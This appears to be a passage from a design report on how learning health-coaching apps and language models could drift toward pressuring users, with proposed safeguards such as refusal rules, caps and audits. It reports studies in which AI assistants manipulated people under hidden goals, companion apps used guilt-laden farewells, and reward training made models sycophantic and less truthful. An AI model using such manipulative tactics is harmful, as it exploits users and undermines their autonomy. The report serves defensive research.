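In the product decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. A third version, also given a list of established psychological tactics, did no better than the one with only a hidden goal. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. The version with the list used pleasant tactics far more than guilt. In emotional conversations, about 46% of its replies tried to make the person feel good, and about 5% tried to make them feel guilty.

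*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of moving people toward one side of a decision about public policy, money or health. In one condition, they also told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to the model.

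In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the instructions asked for it, and 8.8% did when the researchers gave the model only a hidden goal. The second case falls between requested and spontaneous manipulation, because nobody asked for the tactics but the goal made them useful. Neither figure measures the effect of repeated training toward such a goal.

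The model had the least influence on health decisions, where people chose between two invented food supplements. When given manipulative instructions, it reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did. When given only the goal, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Neither condition significantly changed whether people gave up part of their payment for a trial of the supplement or asked to speak to a health adviser. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have reduced its influence, and that the cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from other users.

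People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear. This is only a correlation, and the model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, but it gives some reason to doubt that a reward for persuasion would generally favour guilt. Beliefs changed more in conversations where the model cast doubt on other people or other sources of information.

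*CogManip* (2026) covers a wider range of tactics, with 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 simulated conversations. Its experiments with altered objectives suggest that changing a model's instructions can defend against manipulation. This remedy suits manipulation that comes from the instructions, but it may be less reliable when the model learned to manipulate in training, since El and Zou's models became less truthful despite instructions to be truthful.

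### Apps that resist goodbyes

Some commercial companion apps manipulate users, though the origin of this behavior is unclear. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers used a language model to hold short conversations with the apps, ended each conversation with a farewell, and coded 200 replies per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at a secret or acting hurt. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none.

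In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When it replied with a plain farewell, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it said "I exist solely for you, remember?", they stayed for 42 seconds. The extra engagement came from curiosity and anger, and the researchers found no sign that it came from enjoyment or guilt. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

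A reward based on time or messages would count all of this as success, even the messages from people asking to leave. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others. A reward that covers only the next few minutes would not reflect those effects.

The audit can't show whether the tactics came from training on engagement. Designers may have asked for clingy characters, or a model may have imitated romantic fiction. Williams and colleagues note that Chai has described training its chatbots for engagement, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five, 13.5%, compared with 59% for PolyBuzz. Other companies may train for engagement without disclosing it, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of training. Flourish is also the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time, but a single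 app is weak evidence that its business model made the difference.

### Four conditions for drift

These results suggest that a system that learns from users' responses will drift toward pressure or manipulation if four conditions hold: a pressuring or manipulative tactic is available, the system tries it, using it increases the reward, and no penalty for the harm is large enough to cancel that gain. If any one of these conditions fails, the drift should not occur. Even when all four hold, the system needs enough data to detect the gain.

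The main difference between a message bandit and a language model is which messages each can send. A bandit can send a guilt message only if someone has put one on its list, though it can still learn to send an approved message more often or at a worse moment. A language model can write a guilt message at any time because its training text contains many examples.

A bandit has to explore every option on its list, so it will almost automatically try a manipulative message if the list includes one. A language model learns only from the replies it happens to write. Suppose a coach writes a guilt-inducing reply once in 1,000 conversations, a hypothetical rate. Williams and colleagues sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round, which would give about a 15% chance of at least one such reply in one round and 80% over ten. A company with a million conversations a day would see about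 1,000 such replies daily. The tactic can also develop gradually. If a slightly pushier reply earns a slightly better score, the next round starts with a model that is more likely to write such replies.

Whether a reward reinforces a manipulative tactic depends on what the reward measures and on the users. Rewarding approval reinforced flattery, and rewarding time in the app would reinforce hinting at a secret. Rewarding steps is much less certain to reinforce the use of guilt. The correlations in Akbulut and colleagues' study are evidence against it, and the algorithm in the REINFORCE trial moved from negative to positive messages. But a tactic can be reinforced if it works better than the alternatives on just some users whom the system can recognize, and an average across all users can hide that.

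A penalty for harm must be large enough and cover the harm in question. OpenAI's main reward signal had held sycophancy in check until the company's changes weakened that signal's influence. Williams and colleagues' filter caught false confirmations but missed the subtler steering that replaced them. HeartSteps and Oralytics penalize how often messages are sent, so a message that uses guilt is penalized no more than a kind one.

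The table applies the conditions to two versions of Ruth's app, both rewarded for her steps.

| Condition | Bandit with approved messages | Coach trained on users' steps |
|---|---|---|
| The tactic is available | Only if it is on the list, apart from timing and frequency | Yes |
| The system tries it | Yes, if it is available | Probably, given enough conversations |
| The reward pays for it | Unknown for guilt, likely for extra messages that still add steps | Unknown, but the coach can adapt the tactic to what she says |
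| Nothing charges enough for the harm | True for tone, only partly true for frequency | True unless the designers add a charge that recognizes subtle pressure |

With the bandit, guilt and deception usually don't meet the first condition, but a bandit can still drift toward sending more messages, as DIAMANTE's algorithm did.

Whether the trained coach learns to pressure users depends entirely on the third condition, unless the designers add a suitable penalty. None of these experiments trained a conversational model on how much real people walked, so whether pressure would increase walking is unknown. A company could find out without training a model, by checking in its existing records whether users who had stopped responding walked more after the coach's pushier replies. If they did, training on steps would reward the coach for writing more such replies.

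## Limits set before the assistant runs

Designers can guard against pressure without knowing whether it would increase walking, because a safeguard works if it reliably removes any one of the four conditions for drift. Mobile health research offers several safeguards, but most were built for short lists of messages, and some are much less effective when a language model writes the messages.

### Approved messages

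A bandit algorithm can only use the tactics available to it, so an approved list prevents it from using any tactic left off the list. This protection is strong because it doesn't depend on what the algorithm learns, but it doesn't limit when or how often the algorithm uses the approved tactics.

The list still depends on the reviewers' standards. One of the psychologists' templates in Hofer and colleagues' study begins, "Skipping your 30-minute walk today increases your risk of weight gain". Oralytics messages draw on curiosity and reciprocity (the inclination to return a favour), according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024). These techniques may be harmless in a toothbrushing app, but a personalizing bandit will find the people on whom a borderline message works best. Reviewers should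 therefore judge each message by its effect on the most susceptible user.

A model that writes freely removes this protection. Designers can recover most of it by letting the model select approved text but not write its own. The chatbot in *Clean & Clear* (2025) answers clinicians' questions only with exact quotes from a clinical guideline, and it still found the information about three times as fast as people searching by hand. Ruth's coach could read her reply and pick an approved answer. It could also fill in blanks, such as the name of a park, while ordinary software checks that the rest of the wording is unchanged.

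*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends having a bandit algorithm pick the type of message and a language model write it, because the choice of type then follows an explicit rule that people can inspect. But the rule doesn't cover the wording, so a message about the benefits of exercise can still make Ruth feel guilty.

A fixed list of messages fits people less well. Participants in Hofer and colleagues' study preferred generated messages to templates, but none of the five designs let a model read the person's comments and then choose an approved reply. Such a design might have closed part of the gap.

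Designers who want the assistant to write free text can check each reply against written rules. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians settled on four such rules for mental-health chatbots. One bars the chatbot from giving a dose or instructions for taking any medicine it names. Another bars numeric targets in conversations about disordered eating, which would stop a coach from setting a calorie goal for someone like Elisa. Rules like these work when a checker can recognise a violation in the text. Subtle pressure is harder to define, and Williams and colleagues' filter missed much of it.

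### Silence and hard caps

An app with the option to send nothing may still learn to use that option less often, as DIAMANTE's algorithm did. A hard cap prevents extra contact, however large a gain the algorithm predicts.

A cap prevents what a penalty in the reward only discourages. Suppose the reward subtracts 100 steps for a third message in one day. If the app estimates that the message will add 130 steps on an evening when Ruth is upset, it will send it. With a cap of two messages, it can't. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, makes this point about clinical care, where a system can override an exclusion that is only a large negative reward. Zhao also warns that limiting the expected amount of harm may not be enough when a single violation is severe. For example, a limit that averages one message a day over a week would allow all seven to be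 sent on Sunday.

The cap on prompts belongs in the software that delivers messages, where a fault in the algorithm can't override it. Trella and colleagues class an unreasonable number of prompts as a fault of the highest severity, but note that staff may not detect a weekly excess until the week is over. They suggest sending a prompt with a probability of 50% when the algorithm fails to make a decision. That keeps a trial running, but an ordinary app should send nothing.

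A cap on notifications doesn't limit arguments within a chat, and language models tend to prolong conversations. In *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a small version of GPT-4o with therapists at 3,706 points in 154 counselling sessions. Where the replies differed most, the therapists were more often clarifying something or closing the session, while the model kept the conversation going. The model's replies were also much longer.

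Ruth's coach therefore needs a limit on how often it tries to persuade her, such as once per conversation, but not on how often it answers her questions. Some users will get less encouragement than they want. The app can reduce this problem by letting them raise the limit themselves, as long as the coach can't suggest doing so.

### Ceilings and charges

A ceiling on the reward weakens the third condition, that the tactic earns reward. Ruth's app could stop earning reward once she reaches 150 minutes in a week, much as Oralytics stops counting brushing after 180 seconds. Pushing her further would then earn nothing. The ceiling works equally well with free text, because it applies to minutes walked, not to wording. But it doesn't protect someone who hasn't walked at all, and the app earns no reward for helping an enthusiast do more.

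A penalty for dislikes and opt-outs addresses the fourth condition, that no penalty cancels the gain. In the earlier invented example, the guilt message added 150 steps among resistant users, 60% of whom disliked it, so the penalty had to exceed 250 steps per dislike. Suppose the designers also credit each message with at most 80 steps, and assume for simplicity that everyone in a group responds alike. Planning help still beats guilt for ordinary users, by 80 to 60. For resistant users, the guilt message scores 80 − 0.6c, where c is the penalty per dislike, so a penalty of 134 steps is enough to make sending no message the better choice. The 80-step ceiling and the penalty therefore work better together, but a ceiling of 60 steps would make planning help and guilt score equally for ordinary users.

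Opt-outs are rarer than dislikes, so each needs a much larger penalty. If a guilt message adds 150 steps and makes one more person in 50 turn the app off, the penalty must exceed 150 × 50 = 7,500 steps to stop the assistant from sending it. The designers have to choose the penalty based on how much they think it matters when a message makes someone leave, because step counts alone can't determine it.

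Neither penalty reliably catches manipulation, since people may not dislike a message that has misled them. A penalty for opt-outs can also backfire when the coach writes its own messages, because it can avoid the penalty by talking people out of leaving. An off switch outside the conversation helps, but the coach could still discourage Ruth from using it.

For such a coach, it may be better if a refusal does not reduce the system's reward. While Ruth's requested silence lasts, designers could give the system the reward it had forecast for her, so it would gain nothing by preventing her refusal. The forecast would have to be fair, because a system that received more reward during her silence than in her company would have an incentive to drive her away. This approach also removes the penalty that had discouraged pressure, so it needs a strict rule about what happens after a refusal.

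### Hiding what marks a user as easily led

In the same example, the guilt message raised the average only because the app could recognise the people who responded to it. If designers hide the traits that identify those people from the app, it has to send planning help to everybody, and the average falls from 123 steps to 108.

A real app would also lose some good personalization. The fact that Ruth has ignored five prompts could help the app choose a message that makes her feel guilty, but it could also help the app leave her alone. Designers can keep the second use without the first by giving that fact to a fixed rule that can only reduce contact and withholding it from the algorithm that chooses the tone.

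The algorithm must also not learn each person's response to different tones. If it keeps separate estimates for Ruth, it can learn, without any label, that guilt works on her. Pooling those estimates across users prevents this, but the assistant will then send gentle humour to people who would prefer plain facts.

With a small bandit, designers can list every input and remove the risky ones. They can't do this with a conversation, because the coach has to read what Ruth writes to answer her. Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat gameable users differently even when the only clues came from the conversation. Designers can still keep old conversations out of the coach's memory, so that what Ruth said about her father in week two isn't available in week six. She would then have to repeat useful facts, such as her sore knee, unless she chose to save them.

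### No credit for changing feelings

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose training a system on the effect its action has on the reward, leaving out any effect that passes through a "delicate" part of the situation. They call a part delicate if it's hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Examples include a person's preferences and political beliefs.

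To calculate the credit for a message, the designers first choose a default action, such as silence. They estimate what Ruth's feelings would have been under silence. Then they estimate how far she would walk if she got the message but her feelings stayed as they would have been under silence:

credit = steps(message, feelings under silence) − steps(silence, feelings under silence)

Suppose Ruth walks 40 steps after silence and 190 after a guilt message, but would have walked only 45 if the message hadn't made her feel guilty (these figures are invented). The message earns 150 steps of credit under the ordinary reward and 5 under the path-specific one. A map of a well-lit route, which takes her from 40 steps to 100, might keep nearly all of its 60 steps of credit because it offers practical help.

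Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path for 10 points, while one trained with the new objective goes the long way round for 1 point. If the person falls in by accident, the second agent also takes the short path. Similarly, the objective would remove the app's incentive to upset Ruth, but the app could still benefit from sending her a prompt after a phone call had upset her.

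They also tested the method on simulated recommendation systems that earned a point for each click. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever topics the systems showed them. Treating these preferences as delicate slowed the change without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, because even random recommendations shifted what the users liked. Removing the incentive to influence people makes a system safe only if its unintended influence is harmless.

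This method targets the third condition, and in principle it works for any wording. But it requires estimating how far Ruth would have walked if she had read the message and felt nothing, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone generally can't identify such effects beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also tested only small networks that chose articles, and these are very different from a coach that holds conversations.

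The drawback depends on what the designers call delicate, which the mathematics doesn't determine. If they include all of Ruth's beliefs, the coach isn't rewarded for telling her truthfully that a ten-minute walk counts, so it has no more incentive to persuade her honestly than to deceive her. If they include only guilt, fear and shame, the coach keeps its incentive to inform her but may still gain from giving her a false belief.

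### Motivational interviewing

These safeguards limit what a coach may do but don't cover how it should respond when Ruth objects. For that, Beebo uses motivational interviewing, a style in which counsellors ask permission before giving advice. When clients argue for staying as they are ("sustain talk"), counsellors reflect the objection back accurately, acknowledge that the decision is the client's, and don't argue.

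Suppose Ruth writes that the evening is the only time she has to herself. A better reply than arguing or giving in would acknowledge how much that hour means to her and ask whether she'd like to look at other times or leave it there. If the coach replied that ten minutes isn't much to ask, it would be arguing with her, and if it agreed that exercise doesn't really matter, it would be giving up her goal to keep her comfortable.

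The style is gentle but not neutral. *MIThinker* (2026), a paper on an AI counsellor, reproduces a scale for rating how counsellors handle sustain talk, meaning a client's arguments for the status quo. The top score goes to counsellors who make a marked and consistent effort to weaken those arguments. A coach could therefore earn the top score by patiently weakening Ruth's reasons for refusing. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, argue that persistence is legitimate in this kind of counselling because the client chose the goal. Persistence suits a user who is undecided, but it is no longer justified once she has withdrawn the goal.

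*Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes* (Zhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combined 97 randomized trials with 27,811 participants. Programmes that included motivational interviewing increased activity by the equivalent of 1,323 steps a day, though the researchers rated the certainty of this evidence as low. They found no clear difference between these programmes and others of similar intensity, so the benefit may come from the time and attention people received. They also found no evidence of a benefit after a year. *Motivational interviewing increases physical activity for adults with low back pain* (Barrett, Dunford and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain in that group too.

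These results don't show that motivational interviewing beats other good coaching. It may be a good enough safeguard if it does no worse, because designers could then forbid the assistant from arguing with users without reducing how much they walk by much. But only six of the 105 programmes ran entirely online or through an app, so the finding may not apply to Ruth's coach.

### Whether language models can do it

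In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) had ten models write the therapist's lines in transcripts about alcohol and tobacco. All ten showed fair to good overall competence in motivational interviewing, and none confronted the client. On transcripts of 34 real sessions, the three best models outscored the psychiatrist who had conducted them. The scoring may have favoured the models, because a simple "yeah" can be the best reply but earns no credit. The psychiatrist's median reply was 7 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 27 to 46. Most of the models seldom stressed the client's autonomy, which is what matters most when someone refuses.

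The clients' lines in that test were fixed in advance, so a model's replies could not make them more resistant. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, trained a simulated client that could become more resistant in response to what a model wrote. The eight models they tested provoked resistance at rates from 38% to 52%, including 41% for GPT-5.1 and 44% for Gemini 3 Flash. Counsellors who rated the conversations saw only limited progress after such episodes. The simulation draws on Chinese counselling conversations, and real users elsewhere may resist differently.

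Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, tested an AI coach for physical activity. The software works out which stage of counselling the conversation has reached, plans a reply and then writes it. Eighteen adults pretended to be inactive and chatted with this coach, a newly trained human coach and a scripted chatbot. One expert rated the transcripts and found the AI coach about as faithful to motivational interviewing as the human coach. But people who are pretending have little reason to be truly fed up. When a user goes off topic, the software steers them back. When a user doubts a goal during planning, it tries to build commitment to a new one, which suits someone who wants a different goal but not someone who wants to stop.

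Training a model to avoid confronting resistant clients can make it worse at keeping their goals in view. Chen and colleagues had three small models reply to sustain talk (clients' arguments against changing) from counselling transcripts. The replies rarely gave up on the client's goal (3% to 8.5%), but they often argued or lectured (24% to 60%). The researchers then trained the models to avoid confrontation. In paired comparisons, a judge model rated the trained versions better at respecting the client's autonomy in 51% to 61% of cases, but better at keeping the goal in view in only 38% to 40%. One client said they didn't drink many beers in a row, just five or six over an evening. The original model replied that this could still be binge drinking, while the trained one agreed with the client.

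Simply telling one of the models to roll with resistance worked better. The judge preferred its replies for respecting autonomy 81% of the time, with no significant loss on the goal. This favours instructing Ruth's coach over training it against confrontation. But instructions can lose their effect if the company later trains the coach on steps, as they did with El and Zou's models.

Three people with counselling training also rated some of the replies, and they often disagreed about whether pushing counted as keeping the goal in view. If trained people often disagree about when persistence becomes pushiness, designers shouldn't leave that judgement to the coach in the middle of a conversation.

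### A refusal rule for the walking app

A refusal rule replaces that judgement with events that software can detect. The rule below is a proposal for Ruth's app. Its time limits are meant as reasonable starting points, and no trial has established them.

| What Ruth does | What stops | For how long | Who may raise it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "not tonight", presses snooze, or objects twice in one conversation | Attempts to get her walking | Until the next day, or longer if she chose a longer snooze | The app |
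| Ignores five prompts of one kind in a row | That kind of prompt | Two weeks | The app, with one question about whether she still wants them |
| Asks for no more evening prompts | Evening prompts, in any wording or channel | Eight weeks at least | Ruth at any time, or the app once, after eight weeks |
| Says she doesn't want to walk more, or turns the coach off | All persuasion about walking | Indefinitely | Only Ruth |

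If Ruth doesn't answer a question from the app, it treats her silence as a no and doesn't ask again. The app confirms a refusal in one sentence, without asking why or whether she is sure. A new feature, a new coach or a marketing message doesn't reopen the subject.

If Ruth first objects by saying something like "I'm tired," the coach may use motivational interviewing, reflecting back what she said and offering one alternative. It may not do this if she says "Stop asking me." The coach treats a second objection as a refusal so that it doesn't have to guess when she has had enough.

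Ignored prompts are weaker evidence, so they lead only to a pause. If Ruth usually responds to 40% of prompts, she'll ignore five in a row by chance about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). For someone who responds to 20%, the chance is 33%. A mistaken pause withholds two weeks of prompts, most of which the person would have ignored anyway.

A language model can recognise refusals that don't use the expected words. Song and colleagues describe a system by Karine and Marlin in which a bandit proposes options and a language model filters them using the user's stated preferences. In Ruth's app, the model could add a subject to the blocked list, but the subject would stay there until Ruth removed it or its fixed time limit ended. If the model can't tell how much she is refusing, the app should stay silent that evening and show her the choices as buttons the next time she opens it.

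The rule stops the app from asking again, a tactic that a filter for harmful language would miss if the wording was friendly. It also gives a checker a clear question: does this reply encourage Ruth to walk after she has said no? But it prevents the app from learning that some people who refuse in week six would respond to a better message in week seven.

### When stopping is dangerous

Ruth risks little if the assistant stays silent, but someone who suddenly stops taking an epilepsy medicine may have a seizure. A medication app therefore has to find out whether the person is refusing the reminders or the medicine. If he's tired of the reminders but still takes his pills, the app should stop the reminders. If he has decided to stop the medicine, the app should tell him once, plainly, that stopping suddenly can be dangerous, and offer to put him in touch with a pharmacist or the prescriber.

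The coach should not argue or improvise. Under the clinicians' rules in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, it could explain what a medicine does but not tell the user how to take it. That would also prevent it from inventing a schedule for coming off the drug. The warning should be an approved text, and the coach should earn no reward from this exchange, because a reward would give it an incentive to exaggerate the danger.

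After that, a person should take over. At sign-up, the app can ask the patient whether it may inform the prescriber if he says he is stopping, and it should tell him when it does. If the app secretly contacted relatives or carers without such an agreement, he would be in the same position as Miriam, who feared how her pill record would be used. The prescriber may raise the subject again, because a clinician can find out about side effects, change the treatment and accept an informed refusal. Threats of suicide and other emergencies need their own procedure, which should stay active even if the patient opts out of reminders.

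### People who would later be grateful

The main objection to rules like these is that they abandon people who would have welcomed another push. Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that inactivity causes 9% of premature deaths worldwide. Some people start exercising only because a friend kept pressing them after they said no, and they later thank the friend. An app that gives up after one clear refusal will fail to help such people.

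The objection has some force, but later gratitude is poor evidence that the push was justified. As in Carroll and colleagues' examples, the push may have changed how people judge it. Those who resented it may have deleted the app, so nobody hears from them. A friend can also tell from Ruth's face when to drop the subject, and risks the friendship by misjudging it.

The rule also leaves people more opportunity to change their minds than the objection assumes, because the app can ask again later. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people refuse evening prompts. If the app keeps prompting them, 12 eventually take up walking and are grateful. If it stops and asks once after eight weeks, 8 do. Under the rule, four people miss out on a habit they would have valued, while the 88 who would not have taken up walking either way are spared weeks of prompts they had asked the app to stop. Whether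 that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the real numbers, which a trial could measure by varying when the app asks its single question.

People who know they'll need pushing can ask for it in advance. At sign-up, Ruth could allow the coach to try three times before it accepts a no, as long as she can withdraw that permission with one tap. This would help some of the people the objection is about without letting the app guess who they are.

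## Monitoring, outside review and law

A refusal rule helps Ruth only if the app follows it. Software has faults, and a learning system can learn to pressure her in ways its designers did not foresee, so somebody has to check what the app does once it is running.

### How two trials monitored their algorithms

The Oralytics and MiWaves teams built monitoring systems for their trials. Trella and colleagues describe three levels of severity that help engineers decide which problems to fix first.

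| Level | What the fault puts at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants' experience or the research data | Someone gets far too many messages |
| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn and personalize | Data about a participant's situation don't arrive |
| Green | The accuracy of later analysis | Nobody records which participants a fault affected |

Red and yellow faults were supposed to trigger an automatic email to the engineers. The teams also prepared fallbacks so that participants would still get messages during a breakdown. If the Oralytics algorithm crashed, the app used the last schedule saved on the participant's phone. If the MiWaves algorithm failed to make a decision, another part of the system chose at random whether to send a message. If a daily update failed, MiWaves kept using its previous policy.

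Both teams looked for participants who were getting too many or too few messages. Oralytics staff checked this by hand, and it counted as a red fault only if someone got a message at all 14 decision points in a week or at none. MiWaves automated the check and sent an alert if someone got a message at more than 80% of the week's decision points or at fewer than 20%.

Neither trial detected a fault of this kind. This is surprising for MiWaves, because a participant whose probability of a message stayed at 30% would get two or fewer in a week about 16% of the time, which should have triggered an alert. The check used may have been less strict than the one described.

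These checks also treat a week without messages as one of the most serious faults. That makes sense in a trial, where a participant who gets no messages isn't getting the treatment. In Ruth's app, sending nothing is the correct response to a refusal, so the alarm should go off if the app contacts her after she refuses.

### The faults they found

On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm did not receive this information. Its participant list no longer matched the real one, so it gave some people the decisions it had made for others. The engineers fixed the problem within a day and classed it as yellow, which seems reasonable for a programme with mild messages. In an app that keeps a list of refusals, the same mix-up could send prompts to someone who had asked for none.

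Most of the other faults were ordinary engineering problems. MiWaves ran out of memory twice, which crashed the algorithm. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, explain that the algorithm and the system that delivered its messages shared one machine, so each could bring down the other. Another MiWaves fault made the algorithm get the time of day wrong for participants who had travelled to a different time zone and missed a check-in. In Oralytics, one component didn't wait long enough for the algorithm's schedules and sent some participants blank ones. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, staff noticed this because their dashboard showed that few participants had any messages scheduled.

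When step counts arrived late, the HeartSteps algorithm used estimated counts, which the system did not store and later replaced with the real ones. Ghosh and colleagues report that researchers could no longer reconstruct some of the algorithm's decisions. If Ruth complained about a prompt, a company with this gap in its records couldn't find out why the app had sent it. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams avoided the problem by storing everything the algorithm used. They could then recalculate its estimates after each update and confirm that they matched.

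This kind of monitoring checks whether the algorithm works as designed, not whether users feel pressured. Suppose the MiWaves designers had put "You promised yourself you'd do this" on their list, and the algorithm had sent it to an unhappy participant at 60% of decision points. Every number would have been within its limits, so nobody would have received an alert.

MiWaves came closer to measuring burden by asking participants how much effort its messages took. Ghosh and colleagues found that people thought messages took more effort if they had to open a link or type a reply than if they only had to read and acknowledge them. But this measure could miss the pressure of a guilt message, which takes almost no effort to read.

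### Measures that would detect pressure

A company could look for pressure directly. The measures below are proposals, and most use data that an app like Ruth's would already have.

| Measure | What to count | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Contact after a refusal | Attempts to persuade someone while the refusal rule requires silence | Any at all |
| Guilt and urgency | The share of messages that use either, by user group | A higher share for people who respond less |
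| Opt-outs by message type | Snoozes, muted prompts and deletions in the day after each type of message | More after one type than after others |
| Later regret | Answers from a random sample a few weeks later, including people who left | People wish the app had left them alone, or object once they learn why it sent a message |
| Least responsive tenth | All of the above, for the tenth of users who responded least in the previous month | Results much worse than the average |

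The company should choose the least responsive tenth of users by their behaviour before the measurement period. Otherwise, membership of the group would depend partly on who left because of the messages, and the comparison would be hard to interpret.

Zhao also recommends tracking results for subgroups after launch, because a good average can hide harm to a smaller group. In a hypothetical example, a walking app sends each of its 10,000 users the same number of messages in a month.

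| Result | Other users (90%) | Least responsive tenth | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that use guilt or urgency | 2% | 38% | 5.6% |
| Contacts after a refusal, per 100 users | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Users who turned the app off | 1% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Users who wish it had left them alone | 4% | 34% | 7% |
| Extra steps a day | 200 | 240 | 204 |

The averages look harmless because they hide the pressure on the least responsive tenth of users. In this group of 1,000 people, more than a third of the messages use guilt or urgency, and about a third of the users regret having received them. Across all users, few messages use guilt, fewer than 2% of users leave, and two contacts per 100 users could be mistaken for the result of a software fault. Step counts alone would also hide the problem, because by that measure the app succeeds most with the least responsive tenth.

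If the app chooses from approved messages, staff can label each one for guilt or urgency before the app uses it. If the coach writes its own messages, software has to label them, and people need to check a sample because filters miss subtle cases. They should take that sample from messages sent to the least responsive tenth of users. In the example, 200 of those messages would include about 76 that use guilt or urgency, compared with about 11 in 200 messages sent to all users.

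Small groups also produce noisy figures. Zhao warns that a noisy estimate showing no difference between groups isn't evidence that they are doing equally well. A company with 300 users might need several months of data before it could trust a reassuring result.

### How randomization helps an auditor

These measures can show that a group is doing badly, but not that the messages are the cause. People who dislike prompts may quit the app no matter what it sends them. An auditor can distinguish between the two explanations if the app chooses messages partly at random and records the probability of each choice.

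Suppose an app chooses at random between sending a guilt message and offering planning help. It sends the guilt message 20% of the time to people who usually respond, and 80% of the time to people who have ignored five prompts in a row. The table shows invented results for 2,000 messages, including how many people opted out after each type.

| Users | Opt-outs after guilt | Opt-outs after planning help |
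|---|---|---|
| Usually respond | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Ignored five prompts | 32 of 800 (4%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Total | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

Within each group, people opted out at the same rate whether or not they received guilt messages, so the messages made no difference. The overall opt-out rate was twice as high with guilt messages only because the app sent them mostly to people who were already likely to leave.

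If people who had ignored five prompts had instead opted out 6% of the time after a guilt message and 4% of the time after an offer of planning help, that would be evidence of harm, because the app chose the messages at random. The auditor would need about 1,900 messages of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. If the app always sent these people guilt messages, the auditor could not compare the two kinds.

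Trials such as Oralytics kept their probabilities between 20% and 80% partly to allow this kind of analysis. A large consumer app could randomize far fewer of its decisions. With a million users, randomizing one decision in a hundred would give an auditor 10,000 observations from a single decision point. Zhao recommends that developers report the probabilities and the rules on availability and burden as part of the policy.

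An audit should not expose people to more pressure. The app can randomly replace some of its pushier messages with plain ones or with silence, which gives the auditor a comparison and spares some users a message meant to make them feel guilty. It should not randomize contact with anyone who has refused to be contacted.

The analysis is harder when a language model writes the messages. Its wording varies by chance, but the probability that it will appeal to guilt depends on the conversation, and nobody records that probability. The company can instead randomize the model's instructions, for example by telling it in some conversations not to mention the user's earlier promises. The company should store the instruction, the full reply and the model version.

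### Checks on a trial and on a consumer coach

Someone outside the company must also be able to act on the results. Clinical trial participants have several protections that customers usually lack.

| | Clinical trial | Consumer coach |
|---|---|---|
| Review beforehand | An ethics board weighs the risks against the benefits | Usually only the company's own staff |
| Agreement | Informed consent to a particular study | Terms of service, which many people accept unread |
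| Changes to the system | The protocol restricts them | The company can make them at any time |
| End date | Fixed: 30 days in MiWaves, 70 in Oralytics | None while the subscription lasts |
| Leaving | A right to withdraw without penalty | An off switch or cancellation |
| Interest in keeping people | Complete data | Subscription income |

Ethics review is limited because a board approves a plan before the algorithm has learned from participants, so it can't know which messages the algorithm will learn to send more often. Oralytics ran under trial rules, yet people who stopped opening the app could get more messages. Researchers also have a reason to keep people in a study, since missing data weaken the results. But a fixed end date limits how long a bad policy can continue, and participants can complain to someone outside the trial team.

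An off switch may be quicker to use than a trial's withdrawal procedure, and it works well for users who are fed up. It helps much less when the app has misled users, because they may see no reason to turn it off.

A company that sells subscriptions loses money if nagging drives Ruth away, so it has a reason to avoid making her angry. But it also has a reason to make leaving feel like failure, and if she has paid for a year in advance, annoying her won't reduce its revenue until the renewal date. An outside auditor with access to the logs could provide some of the scrutiny that a trial gets, but only if the company agrees or the law requires it.

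### Whether a guilt message is legal

The law gives Ruth little protection against the message "You missed your walk again. You promised yourself you'd do this." The table shows how the main EU and US rules probably apply to it. These are interpretations, not court rulings.

| Rule | Does it cover the guilt message? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
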